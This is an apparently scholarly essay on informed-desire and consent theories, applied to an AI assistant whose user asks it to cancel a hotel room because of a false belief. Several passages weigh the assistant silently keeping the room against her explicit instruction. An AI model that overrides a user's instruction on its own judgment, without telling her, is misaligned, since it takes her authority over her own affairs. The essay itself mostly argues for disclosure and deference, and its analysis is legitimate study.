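We can also use these numbers to work out how sure the assistant has to be. If *p* is the probability that the conference is in person, keeping the room is worth 14*p* − 4 points, which is positive whenever *p* is above 2/7, or about 29%. Even an assistant who put *p* at 50% would expect keeping the room to be better for Ana by 3 points, because she would gain much more from going than she would lose from an unused room. The threshold would be higher for someone with a cheap ticket to a dull conference.

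The table doesn't include wants for things as means. Ana's wish to cancel results from the calculation, and it disappears when the probability changes. If she dreads the trip, the table should include that. Suppose keeping the room is worth −3 to her even when the conference is in person. With a 98% chance that it is in person, keeping the room is worth −3.02, and she would still want to cancel. But by the formula, she would also have cancelled before reading any announcement, and many people in her position would have done nothing. The model describes someone who always acts on what they think is best, so it leaves out the way people wait for an excuse.

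The calculation also doesn't settle what the assistant may do. Informed-desire theories are accounts of what is good for Ana, and a further argument is needed to show that somebody else may act on that without asking her. Railton expects that people will ordinarily be better judges of their own interests than third parties. This is a good reason for the assistant to let Ana judge the 10 and the −4, though it gives her little reason to distrust the assistant about the conference, which the assistant has looked up.

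### Correcting one belief or all of them

Minimal correction changes *P* for the conference and whatever depends on it. If the conference is in Lisbon, Ana will need her flight and won't be free to look after her sister's children that week, so the assistant also has to correct her assumptions about both. It does not correct any unrelated mistakes.

Full idealization changes far more, and Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how its requirements grow. A person needs full information about the thing they want and, some theorists add, about the alternatives. They must be able to understand the information and reason well. They may also need to have experienced the possibilities, since someone choosing between two films can't tell from a description how each would affect them. With all these requirements in place, the informed person would have experienced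 every life available to them, and critics including Sobel and Rosati doubt that anyone could.

Full idealization may also change *V*. On the more natural reading of Railton, which *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* reports he accepted when asked, learning a great deal can give a person new ultimate desires, as well as better ways to satisfy existing ones. That may be right as an account of a person's good, but a helper who relies on full idealization can no longer say that the calculation uses only the values the person already has.

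Railton thinks the two methods may be connected. People seem to have fairly definite ideas about how someone's desires would change if a few beliefs changed. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change in belief could consist of many small ones, so the facts that settle the small cases might also settle what A+ would want. This assumes that the order of the changes makes no difference in the end, which Railton calls "a big 'if'".

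Williams makes a distinction that supports minimal correction. He allows that a person can have a reason to act without knowing it, because they don't know some fact that would move them to act. But he thinks the fact has to be closely and immediately relevant to what they are doing. Otherwise we say only that they *would* have a reason if they knew. The location of the conference is clearly relevant enough to Ana's request, but the possibility that she might discover a talent for pottery after years of reflection and give up conferences is not.

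Minimal correction also has limits when a person has many options. A helper who corrects only the grounding belief may know that the request is a bad idea without knowing what the person would want instead. Once Lonnie learns what milk does to a dehydrated stomach, he no longer has a reason to drink it, but he still doesn't know what to drink. For that he needs to know more, such as that clear liquids would help and where he could buy some. Ana doesn't have this problem because she has only two options, so ruling out one leaves the other.

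### Two errors that cancel out

A person can also hold two false beliefs that cancel out. In an invented example, a man asks his assistant to book a taxi for 2:00. He believes that his train leaves at 3:00 and that the drive to the station takes forty minutes, and he likes to arrive twenty minutes early. In fact, the train leaves at 2:40 and the drive takes twenty minutes.

| What the assistant corrects | Taxi | Arrival | Result |
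|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2:00 | 2:20 | Twenty minutes early, as he likes |
| Only the length of the ride | 2:20 | 2:40 | Misses the train |
| Only the time of the train | 1:40 | 2:00 | Waits forty minutes |
| Both | 2:00 | 2:20 | Twenty minutes early, as he likes |

Suppose the assistant knows how long the ride takes but hasn't looked at the timetable. Under minimal correction, it moves the taxi to 2:20, and the man misses a train he would have caught if the assistant had done what he said.

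The same thing could happen to Ana. Keeping the room was worth 10 to her if the conference was in person, but only assuming she could attend. If the conference is full and her registration never went through, the room is worth −4 to her wherever the conference takes place, and her mistaken request to cancel would have saved her the money. "Holding her values fixed" is therefore harder than it sounds, because the values people put on outcomes often depend on unstated beliefs.

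A defender of full idealization can reply that only partial corrections have this problem, since the last row of the table gives the right answer. But no helper can correct everything. If Railton is right that a series of small corrections can lead to full information, the taxi example shows that someone who stops partway may be worse off than if they had never started.

A defender of minimal correction has a better reply, which is to check the beliefs the new choice depends on before acting. A 2:20 taxi leaves less room for error about the train, so the timetable is worth checking first. Ana's assistant should likewise look for a registration email before relying on the 9.72. This requires slightly more than correcting the grounding belief, but far less than working out what Ana would want if she knew everything.

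If the assistant can't check, its calculation can include the chance of other mistakes. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the train leaves at 2:40 and a 95% chance that it leaves at 3:00. Moving the taxi to 2:20 saves the man twenty minutes of waiting if the train leaves at 3:00 but makes him miss it if it leaves at 2:40. The change is worth making only if missing the train is less bad for him than 0.95 × 20 ÷ 0.05 = 380 minutes of waiting. If it is the last train of the day, the assistant should probably leave the taxi at 2:00.

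The defender can add that a second mistake, unknown to the assistant, is as likely to make the request worse as to rescue it, so fixing the known mistake should help on average. This is persuasive for a single request like Ana's, but less so for habits. Railton describes how Lonnie, after the milk has made him feel worse, happens to buy some 7-Up, drinks several bottles and gradually recovers. The next time he falls ill abroad, he may look for 7-Up again, perhaps for purely superstitious reasons. Experience has changed what he wants without correcting what he believes. Someone who noticed only the superstition and talked him out of the drink would deprive him of something that was good for him. When a request has worked well many times, a helper who finds a false belief behind it should first ask why it has worked.

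## The case for telling the person and letting them decide

The assistant could write back to Ana: "I think the conference is still in Lisbon. The announcement you saw was for another event. Should I still cancel?" If she says to keep the room, the assistant can do so without overriding her. Her answer should also satisfy people who would have kept the room for her sake, because they no longer need to predict what she wants. And if she was dreading the trip and still wants to cancel, the assistant finds that out before keeping a room she doesn't want.

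By telling the person, the assistant may also find out that it was wrong. Ana may have heard something from the organizers that morning that the conference website doesn't mention yet. If the assistant acts on its own view of the facts without telling her, she has no chance to correct it.

Telling Ana also lets her fix the rest of her plans. As long as she believes the conference is online, she may cancel her flight or promise to look after her sister's children. This is a serious problem for silent substitution, because if nobody corrects her, she will stay at home and pay for an empty room in Lisbon. Yudkowsky's Fred, by contrast, can enjoy his diamond without ever learning that he asked for the wrong box.

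### When a mistake undoes permission

Another argument, a moral one, is that the assistant may not rely on Ana's words alone. By asking it to cancel her booking, she permits it to do something a stranger may not. Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, calls consent valid when it releases someone from a duty. He writes mainly about medicine but means his central claims to apply elsewhere. If Ana's mistake makes her permission invalid, the assistant can't justify cancelling by pointing to her message.

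The clearest cases of invalid consent involve lies. In *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, Dougherty argues that deceiving someone into sex invalidates their consent whenever the lie hides a "deal breaker", even one as ordinary as the liar's profession. But Ana's assistant hasn't lied to her, and in *Deception and Consent* Dougherty defines deception as intentionally causing a false belief, explicitly excluding omissions that merely let an existing one persist. So if it is wrong for the assistant to cancel without telling Ana that her belief is false, it must be wrong for some reason other than deception.

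In that chapter, Dougherty distinguishes two ways of explaining why false beliefs undermine consent. On a *duty-first* account, consent fails because the other party breached a duty to the person, such as a duty not to lie or to share certain facts. On an *awareness-first* account, consent fails because the person lacked the awareness that consent requires, whether they were careless or someone lied to them. What the other party knew then affects only how much we should blame them. Many people find this counterintuitive, but a duty-first account still has to explain which duties matter and why.

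In one example, Candace asks to store antique skis in Courtney's basement, and Courtney agrees. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. On Dougherty's earlier view, people waive only the rights they intend to waive, so Courtney's consent is invalid, although Candace has a full excuse.

Bromwich and Millum (2018) object in *Lies, Control, and Consent* that this view would require far too much checking. They think that people who have reason to suspect that someone's consent is invalid should normally find out. For example, a doctor whose patient seems confused after a head injury has to assess whether the patient can make decisions. But there is nearly always some unknown fact that would change a person's mind. If any such fact makes consent invalid, two near strangers would have to spend at least an hour going through possible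 deal breakers before having sex. An assistant would have to question Ana at similar length before booking her lunch.

They also think the view confuses violation with regret, because people often discover afterward that an experience had some feature they would have refused. In a footnote, they raise a problem much like that of the man with two false beliefs about his train. Someone might consent knowing none of the facts or all of them, but refuse if they learned only one. It isn't obvious why that one fact should undo their consent.

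Bromwich and Millum think consent fails when the other party wrongfully controls the decision. Candace knew no more about the skis than Courtney did, so she could not have controlled Courtney's decision, and the consent was valid.

Bromwich and Millum had developed this idea earlier in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (2013), where they imagine a trial of a drug with risks A, B, C and D. The researcher tells a volunteer about A and B and says there may be unknown risks, and the volunteer agrees to take the drug. The consent seems valid if nobody knows about C or D, but invalid if the researcher knows about C and doesn't mention it. The volunteer understands the same things in both cases, so the difference must come from what the researcher knew and withheld.

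Bromwich and Millum call it *fraudulent disclosure* when someone asking for permission voluntarily withholds or misrepresents a fact that they know and have reason to think would affect the decision. The person withholding the fact may mean well. In 1963, researchers at a Brooklyn hospital injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients without telling them what the cells were, because the researchers thought the word "cancer" would cause needless anxiety. Bromwich and Millum point out that this worry was evidence that the patients might have refused.

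Ana's case doesn't quite fit the definition, since nobody asked for her permission and she had already decided when she wrote. But if the assistant notices her mistake and says nothing, its silence is why she doesn't withdraw the request. The assistant has then decided which facts she gets to consider, and the researcher's silence about risk C was wrong for the same reason. The assistant couldn't avoid the problem by refusing to look at the conference website, because Bromwich and Millum treat deliberately avoiding a relevant fact as another form of illegitimate control. They are more lenient about incompetence, and hold that a researcher who has failed to learn about a widely reported risk wrongs the volunteer, but that the volunteer's consent may still be valid.

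In his later work on informed consent, Dougherty also considers what the other party knows. He holds that if someone fails in a duty to help a person decide, and that failure explains the person's choice, they can't use the choice to justify interfering with what belongs to the person. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 couldn't have warned of dangers that nobody had discovered, but one who did so in 2000, knowing that radium was radioactive, could have warned the patient and can't appeal to the patient's agreement.

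Dougherty adds that if the other party knows someone made a choice because they weren't in a good enough position to make it, the other party can't rely on that choice, even if they can do nothing to help. In his example, a medic could pull a trapped refugee from the rubble, with a 50% risk of paralysis, or wait for engineers, with a 10% risk that the shelter collapses first. They share no language, so the medic can't explain any of this. The refugee gives a thumbs-up to being moved. Dougherty thinks the gesture isn't enough to justify moving the refugee, so the medic has to act in the refugee's best interests, which plausibly include their preferences and values.

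These accounts disagree about an assistant that never noticed Ana's mistake. On an awareness-first account, it may have lacked her permission but had a good excuse, while Bromwich and Millum would say that it had her permission. They disagree much less about an assistant that knows about the mistake. Whether the problem is Ana's ignorance or the assistant's silence, the assistant shouldn't cancel as if her message settled the matter. But how much a person needs to know depends on the choice. Dougherty similarly thinks that sobriety matters to a different degree for getting a tattoo than for riding a roller coaster. Ana presumably needs to know less to cancel a refundable hotel room than to agree to surgery.

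Even when a request is invalid, the assistant needs permission to do something else instead. This is easy to miss in Ana's case, because keeping the room only requires leaving the booking alone. But if the man who asked for a taxi at 2:00 was mistaken about the length of the ride, his assistant needs his permission to book one for 2:20, and the obvious way to get it is to tell him about the mistake and ask.

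Sometimes the assistant can't tell the person in time. If Ana is on a flight and the hotel starts charging a fee before she lands, the assistant, somewhat like the medic, has to act on its best estimate of what she would want if she knew the facts. So anyone who prefers disclosure still needs that standard as a fallback.

The assistant may also be unable to share what it knows. Suppose it works for the organizers too, and they have told it in confidence that the conference will stay in Lisbon. Bromwich and Millum think other people's privacy can outweigh the duty to disclose, but that whoever withholds information for this reason should tell the person they are doing so. The assistant could tell Ana that it knows something relevant it can't discuss, and suggest she check with the organizers before cancelling.

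### A standard for acting on someone's claims

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, turn a similar idea into a precise standard for AI agents, which they went on to test. An instruction asks for an act that relies on certain claims, and the user either states these claims or takes them for granted. Someone who writes "delete the folder, it's empty" states one. The agent may act only if each claim reaches one of these states before the user loses the chance to object:

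- *Settled*: what the agent has observed shows that the claim is true.
- *Resolved*: the agent has raised the claim with the user as an open question, and the user has either decided it in favor of the act or authorized the act as it stands.
- *Disclosed*: the agent has told the user about the claim while it is still possible to undo the act.

Zhao and colleagues call such an act "licensed", and write the definition as follows:

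*a is licensed ⟺ for every φ in Π(u): σ ⊆ φ, or φ ∈ Qₐ ∩ Vₐ, or φ ∈ Dₐ*

Here *a* is the act, *u* is the instruction and *Π(u)* is the set of claims the act relies on. *σ* is the set of possible situations that fit what the agent has observed, so *σ ⊆ φ* means the claim φ holds in all of them. *Qₐ* contains the claims the agent has put to the user, *Vₐ* those on which the user has approved the act, and *Dₐ* those the agent has disclosed in time.

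The standard draws on linguistics. People routinely take things for granted when they speak, and listeners accept them, in the philosopher David Lewis's words, "provided that nobody objects". Zhao and colleagues suggest that for an AI agent, a record that contradicts the user can count as an objection. The conference website, which refutes Ana's claim, would be such a record, so her assistant can't treat the claim as settled. It has to ask her first, or cancel and tell her while it can still get the room back.

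This standard is stricter about false reasons than the Roman rule on gifts in wills. Even though Ana gave her reason as a fact and not as a condition, the assistant has to deal with it before relying on her instruction. But the standard applies only to acting, so it doesn't rule out keeping the room and never telling her, since that cancels nothing. An objection to that silence has to rest on Ana's authority over her booking or on how the silence is likely to harm her.

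### What asking costs

Suppose the assistant is sure about the conference and thinks there is a 20% chance that Ana would still cancel if she knew. Wrongly cancelling would leave her 10 points worse off, and wrongly keeping the room would leave her 4 points worse off. Asking would leave her *c* points worse off, because it interrupts her and she has to take time to reply.

| What the assistant does | Expected loss |
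|---|---|
| Cancels | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Keeps the room and says nothing | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |
| Asks, then does what she says | *c* |

Cancelling is clearly the worst option unless asking Ana would be extraordinarily burdensome. Asking is better than silently keeping the room if the burden, *c*, is below 0.8, a fifth of what an unwanted room would cost her. One short message will usually fall below that, though it might not if she is asleep or about to give a talk. She may also reply too late. If there is a 50% chance that she answers in time, and the assistant keeps the room when she doesn't, asking is worthwhile only if *c* is below 0.4.

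The advantage of asking depends on how unsure the assistant is. If *q* is the chance that Ana would still cancel, cancelling has an expected loss of 10(1 − *q*) and keeping the room has one of 4*q*. These are equal when *q* is 5/7, or about 71%, and asking is then worthwhile if it loses less than about 2.9 points. When *q* is 5%, it must lose less than 0.2. An overconfident assistant will therefore ask too rarely. If the real chance is 50%, silently keeping the room has an expected loss of 2, but an assistant that thinks the chance is 20% will expect a loss of only 0.8, so it won't ask if asking loses 1 point.

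The figure of 0.8 for silence also depends on Ana finding out about the conference some other way before it starts. If she doesn't, silence is worse for her than cancelling, because she misses the conference and still pays for the room.

If Ana is bound to find out and the loss from asking is more than 0.8, the case for asking has to rest on something other than expected loss. The most plausible reason to ask is that the decision is hers. Bromwich and Millum think it is wrong to control someone's decision without authorization, even if the control doesn't invalidate their consent. Dougherty thinks the value of transparency can justify a duty to disclose facts even when a person's consent would be valid without them. On either view, an assistant that keeps the room without telling Ana may wrong her even if she would have agreed.

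Trust is also a reason to ask, but it should be counted as part of the expected loss. If Ana finds out that her assistant kept quiet and starts checking everything the assistant does, that extra work is part of the loss.

If we count the wrong of overriding Ana as a loss of 2 points, asking her is worthwhile as long as the burden of asking is at most 2.8 points. People who think of her authority as a right may dislike measuring it in points. But without some limit, the assistant would have to wake her in the middle of the night to correct a misunderstanding about the hotel breakfast.

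Often the assistant can do better than asking first by keeping the room and telling Ana right away: "I've kept the room for now, because the conference is still in Lisbon. You can cancel for free until Friday, so let me know if you'd still like to." Suppose we subtract 0.1 points when Ana has to read a message and another 0.3 when she has to reply. Asking first then loses 0.4 points every time. Keeping the room and telling her loses an average of 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.16 points, because in 80% of cases she is happy with the result and doesn't need to reply.

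The assistant could instead cancel and tell her at once, but she would then have to reply in 80% of cases. If there is also a 10% chance that it couldn't get the room back, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.14. These numbers hold only if she reads her messages in time. If she doesn't see the message until Saturday, she may be left with a room she doesn't want. An assistant that asked first and got no answer by Friday would face the same risk if it kept the room.

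Keeping the room postpones what Ana asked for, so someone who favors doing what was said may object. But the delay costs her nothing before Friday, and she can end it with a one-word reply. A more serious worry is that she may find it harder to cancel a room her assistant has just taken the trouble to save, particularly if she was looking for an excuse to cancel.

### Whether telling people informs them

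The calculation assumes that Ana will know where the conference is once she has read the message. Research on medical consent gives some reason to doubt that disclosure works so well. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, report that studies over several decades have found that clinical trial participants have a variable and often poor understanding of key facts, including the expected risks and the experimental nature of the treatment. Many participants think that research procedures are done for their own benefit. Part of the problem is that consent forms are hard to read. Millum and Bromwich cite a study which found that the standard wording American medical schools provided for these forms was at a tenth-grade reading level on average. About half of American adults are commonly estimated to read at an eighth-grade level or below.

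Ana has much less to understand than these participants, who may be ill or frightened and have to make sense of unfamiliar procedures. The findings are probably more relevant to someone who asks a bank to move a pension because of a mistake about tax. Still, even a small chance of misunderstanding matters when the helper's guess is already good. Suppose there is a chance *m* that Ana skims the message, misses the point and repeats her instruction. The assistant then wrongly cancels the room in the 80% of cases where she would want it if she understood. The expected loss from asking becomes *c* + 0.8 × *m* × 10, or *c* + 8*m*. If *m* is 10%, the loss is at least 0.8, and asking is no longer better than silently keeping the room, provided that Ana will learn the truth in time some other way.

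Bromwich and Millum think that people can give valid consent without understanding everything they are told. They imagine Dawn, who volunteers for an asthma study, gets bored with the consent form within two minutes and goes back to watching television. Unlike people who would rather not know what the form says, she has no objection to knowing. Her consent may still be valid, because the researcher owed her only a *fair opportunity* to understand. The researcher must be willing and able to explain the study in a way that Dawn could reasonably be expected to follow, and must let her know that the explanation is available. A researcher who knows about a common misunderstanding has to take it into account. Similarly, an assistant that mentions the conference in the ninth line of a weekly summary hasn't given Ana much of an opportunity to understand.

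This is a good answer to the charge that the assistant wronged Ana. It is less satisfying to someone who wants Ana to get what she would want if informed, because she could skim a clear message and still lose the room.

Some evidence suggests that correcting people's beliefs changes what they want. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) say their earlier research found that inaccurate folk theories could shape students' educational preferences, and that correcting those theories changed the preferences. This lends some support to telling people, because it suggests they can absorb a correction and revise their plans. But Kanwal and Tran mention the result in one sentence and don't say how large the changes were or how long they lasted. The result also doesn't show that the students would have kept their new preferences if they had known still more.

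Kanwal and Tran propose a rule for AI systems based partly on this finding. For each belief that influences a person's preferences, the expected error after an interaction should be no greater than the error before it:

*E[ε(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ ε(bₜ)*

Here *bₜ* is the belief at time *t* and *ε* measures how far it is from the truth. The rule forbids making Ana's mistake worse but doesn't require correcting it, so an assistant could follow it and still cancel without telling her. They add that a system "may also help reduce" such errors where it has reliable evidence.

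How a helper tells someone the facts can also affect the decision. Kanwal and Tran describe experiments by Kahneman and Tversky in which people favored a medical treatment more when they heard about survival rates than about death rates, although the probabilities were identical. They also cite research in which people's preferences depended on whether they had to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Ana might react differently to "Good news, your trip is still on" and "I'm afraid the conference hasn't moved after all". If she is eager to go, the wording probably won't matter. But if she is undecided, her answer may partly reflect how the assistant put the question, and not just what she wants.

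A helper can also influence people by choosing what to show them. Kanwal and Tran cite a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people in which changing what appeared in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed, even without any persuasive content. Choosing a hotel room is a very different situation, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI assistant would sway Ana by giving her a fact and asking what she wants to do. But an assistant that prefers one outcome could push her toward it while saying only true things, so letting her decide doesn't guarantee that her choice is independent of the assistant. The safest message is probably a short one that says where the conference is, how sure the assistant is and how long she has to decide.

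### If Ana doesn't believe it

Ana may read the message and reply that the assistant is wrong. Dougherty discusses a patient who responds this way to a nurse. The nurse correctly explains that a doctor will put a tube down his throat to take cells from his stomach lining. The patient says that she must be confused, because last time the tube was for taking photographs, but adds that he is happy to have either procedure. Dougherty thinks the patient has validly consented to the removal of cells, even though he doesn't believe it will happen, because he can conceive of that procedure and has made clear that he accepts it.

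Ana could do the same by writing, "You're wrong, but cancel it either way." Her request would no longer depend on the false belief, so the assistant could rightly cancel. If she writes only "You're wrong, cancel it", she hasn't said what she would want if the assistant is right. The assistant could ask, "If it does turn out to be in Lisbon, would you still want to cancel?" She can answer that without admitting a mistake.

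The assistant should also treat Ana's disagreement as evidence that the conference has moved. Suppose it was 98% sure that the conference was in Lisbon. Ana will certainly insist if she is right, and there is a 20% chance that she will insist if she is wrong. After she insists, the assistant's confidence should fall to about 91%, because 0.98 × 0.2 ÷ (0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02) ≈ 0.91. Now suppose it had first sent her the organizers' page, and there was only a 1% chance that she would read it and still insist if she was wrong. Its confidence should then fall to about 33%. So it makes sense to show Ana the evidence before deciding that she is being stubborn.

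If Ana still says to cancel, the assistant has probably done enough. Dougherty thinks that someone who sees that an explanation has failed will often have to try again, but not indefinitely. He also thinks that people can sometimes accept the risks of facts they have tried and failed to understand, if they know roughly how likely and how bad the consequences are. The refugee in the rubble is his example of someone who knows too little to do this. Ana is in a much better position, because she has heard and rejected the fact and understands what it would mean for her trip.

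The standard Zhao and colleagues propose also lets her insist on cancelling, because a user can authorize an act as it stands without agreeing with the agent about the facts. If she does, the assistant can cancel the room and tell her how long she has to get it back.

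## Whether an informed version of a person speaks for the person who asked

If the assistant can't reach Ana in time, it has to go by what she would want if she were better informed. This makes sense only if the wants of a better-informed Ana count as hers. In small cases, few people doubt that they do. Loeb (1995) begins *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* with examples about himself. However thirsty he was, he would no longer want the liquid in a glass if he learned that it was poison, not water. He would no longer want to see a man hanged if he learned that the man was the defense attorney, not the accused. In each case, the new information seems to have improved his desire.

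Loeb nevertheless criticizes informed-desire theories. He and several other philosophers object mainly to full idealization. A helper who corrects one belief attempts much less, so some of their objections don't apply.

### Comparing every possible life

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind these theories as a "birds-eye point of view", from which people could see what each of their possible lives would be like. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argues that nobody could occupy such a viewpoint. His argument runs roughly as follows:

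1. To settle what is good for someone, the informed self has to compare all the lives open to that person.
2. It can judge some of those lives only by experiencing them.
3. Experiencing some lives makes it impossible to experience others as the person living them would.
4. So no single informed self can compare them all.

Sobel later illustrated the third step with first kisses. An informed self that has already experienced several of a person's possible first kisses can't experience the next one the way someone who has never kissed anybody would.

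If the informed self forgets each life before it starts the next, it judges each one without remembering the others, and somebody has to combine the judgments if they conflict. Sobel also doubts that a fully informed self would value things as people do. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, he says that the limitations that full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

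*Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the writer Gwern, replies that the argument demands an informed self that never errs, which no moral theory could supply. It also reports two replies from 2006 graduate theses. Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives in pairs, with a points system to break ties, and thought the ranking could be accurate without being perfectly precise. Anton Tupa argued that an informed self could judge a life from facts about it, without living it.

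Tupa's reply is more useful for defining a person's good. Campbell's works well if the ranking is a way of finding out which life is better. But on many informed-desire theories, the informed self's preference *makes* one life better than another, so it is unclear what an imprecise ranking would be wrong about.

Ana's assistant can ignore this problem. To decide about the room, Ana doesn't have to know what it would be like to live every life available to her, or even how the trip will turn out. She didn't know how it would turn out when she booked it, and minimal correction doesn't supply that knowledge. Murphy observes that a theory that requires less than full information might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms, and minimal correction requires only that Ana know where the conference is.

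### Whether the informed person is still the same person

Rosati's main objection concerns authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. In Shemmer's account of her argument, this means that if Ana learned that her informed self wanted something for her, this should matter to her. But full information would give a person so much new knowledge and experience that their personality would change. The actual person could reasonably say that this adviser is "not really her", and then it is unclear why the adviser's wishes should count.

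Shemmer imagines an uneducated laborer whose informed self has studied mathematics and come to enjoy proving complicated theorems. The informed self would love to work on a hard problem, but that hardly shows that working on one would be good for the laborer. Rosati also worries that becoming informed might give a person traits, such as cruelty, that ought to disqualify them as an adviser.

Murphy compares these objections with two criticisms of Rawls, who asked which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Michael Sandel thought the people in this thought experiment were too abstract to make such a choice, much as Sobel thinks an informed self has lost the limits that allow people to value things. Ronald Dworkin questioned whether a choice by imaginary people could bind real ones. Similarly, Ana hasn't agreed to keep the room just because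 she would agree to it.

Rosati concedes that the informed self need not be the same person in the ordinary sense. She says it may be enough that its standpoint addresses the concerns that led people to look for one. In a related argument, she says these theories identify people with their current motives, although people may hold ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu (1997) replies that personal ideals are themselves part of what motivates people, so an informed self can take them into account. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay about Yudkowsky's proposal, suggests that the informed self could keep an accurate model of the original person and use it to predict how that person would experience a change, instead of judging the change by its own reactions.

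None of these repairs is necessary when the person is missing only one ordinary fact. Ana would have the same job, friends and tastes after reading the correct announcement, and she learns facts like this many times a day. Rosati's later proposal also supports this conclusion. As Sobel (2009) describes it in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Rosati looks to the desires people would have under conditions that they accept as authoritative when they are sober and aware. Ana would almost certainly accept knowing where a conference is as a good condition for deciding whether to go.

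### Ways of presenting a fact

Brandt's definition of rational desire requires a person to picture the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. Velleman objects that the resulting desires depend on how the facts are presented. A number, a photograph and a story can convey the same danger but leave people with different desires. If the fact doesn't determine which presentation to use, there may be no single answer to what a person would want "if informed".

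Loeb raises a related worry, as does Allan Gibbard in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), that vivid knowledge can distort people's wants as well as improve them. For example, a woman is looking forward to flying to her sister's wedding and knows that plane crashes are extremely rare. If she pictured every recent crash in detail, she might decide to stay home, although she would have learned nothing new about the risk. It would be odd to conclude that she never really wanted to go.

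Sobel's account of idealization offers a partial reply. He thinks theorists idealize to give people an accurate understanding of their options. Pictures that make a crash seem likely don't do that, so his account gives a reason to exclude them. But it doesn't help us choose between two equally accurate presentations.

*Against utilitarianism* also reports Loeb's concern about where to stop adding information, since a person's verdicts could keep changing as more facts came in. Brandt limited the facts to the science of the person's own day, but Loeb thinks this makes what is good for someone depend implausibly on the period they live in. A helper doesn't have this difficulty, because it has to act on what people can find out at the time.

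Minimal correction also avoids most of the worry about distortion, since the assistant only needs to suppose that Ana knows where the conference is and doesn't ask her to picture it repeatedly. It doesn't answer Velleman's objection, though. In an invented example, Maya asks a travel agent to book her on a glacier walk and says she is only willing to go because nobody has ever been hurt on it. The agent knows that one of the company's 40,000 customers broke a leg and waited six hours on the ice for a rescue team. Maya would probably still book the walk if she heard only that one customer in 40,000 had been hurt, but she might not if she heard about the six-hour wait.

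It is sensible for the agent to imagine her hearing both, but she might still react differently depending on which she heard first, or whether she saw a photograph. An agent who wants the commission could easily persuade himself that the figure is the fairest way to put it. He could check himself by imagining several honest ways of telling her and asking whether she would make the same decision after each. If she would, what she would want once informed is clear enough to act on. If not, there may be no definite answer to what she would want, and he can't use one to justify departing from her request.

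### If wants make things good, why correct them?

David Enoch raised a more basic problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005). It makes sense to replace a watch's dying battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a working watch is more likely to be right. But if the watch's reading determined the time, a dying battery couldn't make the reading wrong. Informed-desire theorists say that people's desires make things good for them, so they need a reason to replace actual desires with informed ones. If their reason is that actual desires give the wrong answers, they seem to be relying on some other standard of what is good.

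Enoch considered and rejected several replies to his objection. He thought it isn't enough for a theory to give the right answers, because many different theories could be built to give the same ones. He also thought it isn't enough that people ordinarily try to imagine an option more fully when they are unsure about it, because they do this assuming, rightly or wrongly, that its value is already there to be discovered. He allowed that philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value are in a better position. As Sobel points out, Brandt and Railton offered their theories as revisions of this kind, so Enoch's conclusion is weaker than it first appears.

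Sobel answers that a misinformed desire is for a thing only as the person imagines it. He mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. She does want to marry him, but the marriage she imagines is nothing like the one she would get. If wanting something makes it good for a person, theorists have a reason to count the desires that respond to what the thing is really like.

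Sobel compares idealization with a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean the person's palate between flavors, vary the order and make sure the person is equally hungry each time. These precautions give the person an accurate impression of each flavor, and the testers can design them without any view about which flavor ought to win. Sobel also thinks it unlikely that informed-desire theorists set out to rig the results, because people who wanted particular answers would probably not choose a procedure whose answers are so hard to know.

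This is a good reply to the charge that idealization is arbitrary, but Sobel may not be able to meet its requirements. He asks for desires formed with "complete and accurate information" about what an option would be like, but in 1994 he argued that nobody could have such information about every possible life. He accepts that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide an accurate forecast. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

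Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, avoids idealized desires by counting only what people actually want for its own sake. If someone gets what they asked for and is disappointed, that suggests they never wanted it for its own sake. Murphy likewise defends a simple desire theory, in which what is good for people depends on what they actually want, not on what they would want if informed. Such a theory can explain Ana's mistake without appealing to an idealized Ana, because she already wants to attend the conference and avoid wasting money, and cancelling the room will achieve neither.

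Enoch thinks Hubin also has to explain why some actual desires count and others don't. In Ana's case the explanation is easy, because she wants to cancel only as a means. That explanation doesn't work for the woman and her sweetheart if she wants the marriage for its own sake. Someone who thinks the marriage would be bad for her has to either say that it would frustrate her other desires or go back to asking what she would want if she knew him better.

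Enoch's challenge is much less serious for a helper than for a theory of well-being. The assistant uses Ana's informed want to find out what her existing aims require, not to claim that the want makes keeping the room good for her. What her aims require doesn't depend on the assistant's guess, so the assistant has the same reason to correct her belief about the conference as a watch's owner has to replace the battery, which is to get an accurate answer.

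### What an informed self could reasonably recommend

In Railton's theory, the informed self says what it would want the actual person to want. Shemmer finds four ways to read this and thinks each has a problem.

| What the informed self wants | Shemmer's objection |
|---|---|
| The person should simply have the recommended desire | The desire would appear from nowhere, unconnected to the person's beliefs and plans |
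| The person should have it, assuming they also know everything | The actual person would be no different from the informed self |
| The person should have it after learning that the informed self recommends it | The informed self still has no standard for deciding what to recommend |
| The person should have it after learning of the recommendation, if it would then be rational to adopt it | Some things that seem good for people no longer count |

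He thinks only the last reading is coherent. On that reading, the informed self can recommend a desire only if the person, or someone they had good reason to trust, could see the justification for it. The man about to drink petrol passes this test easily, since he doesn't want to die and somebody could show him what is in his glass.

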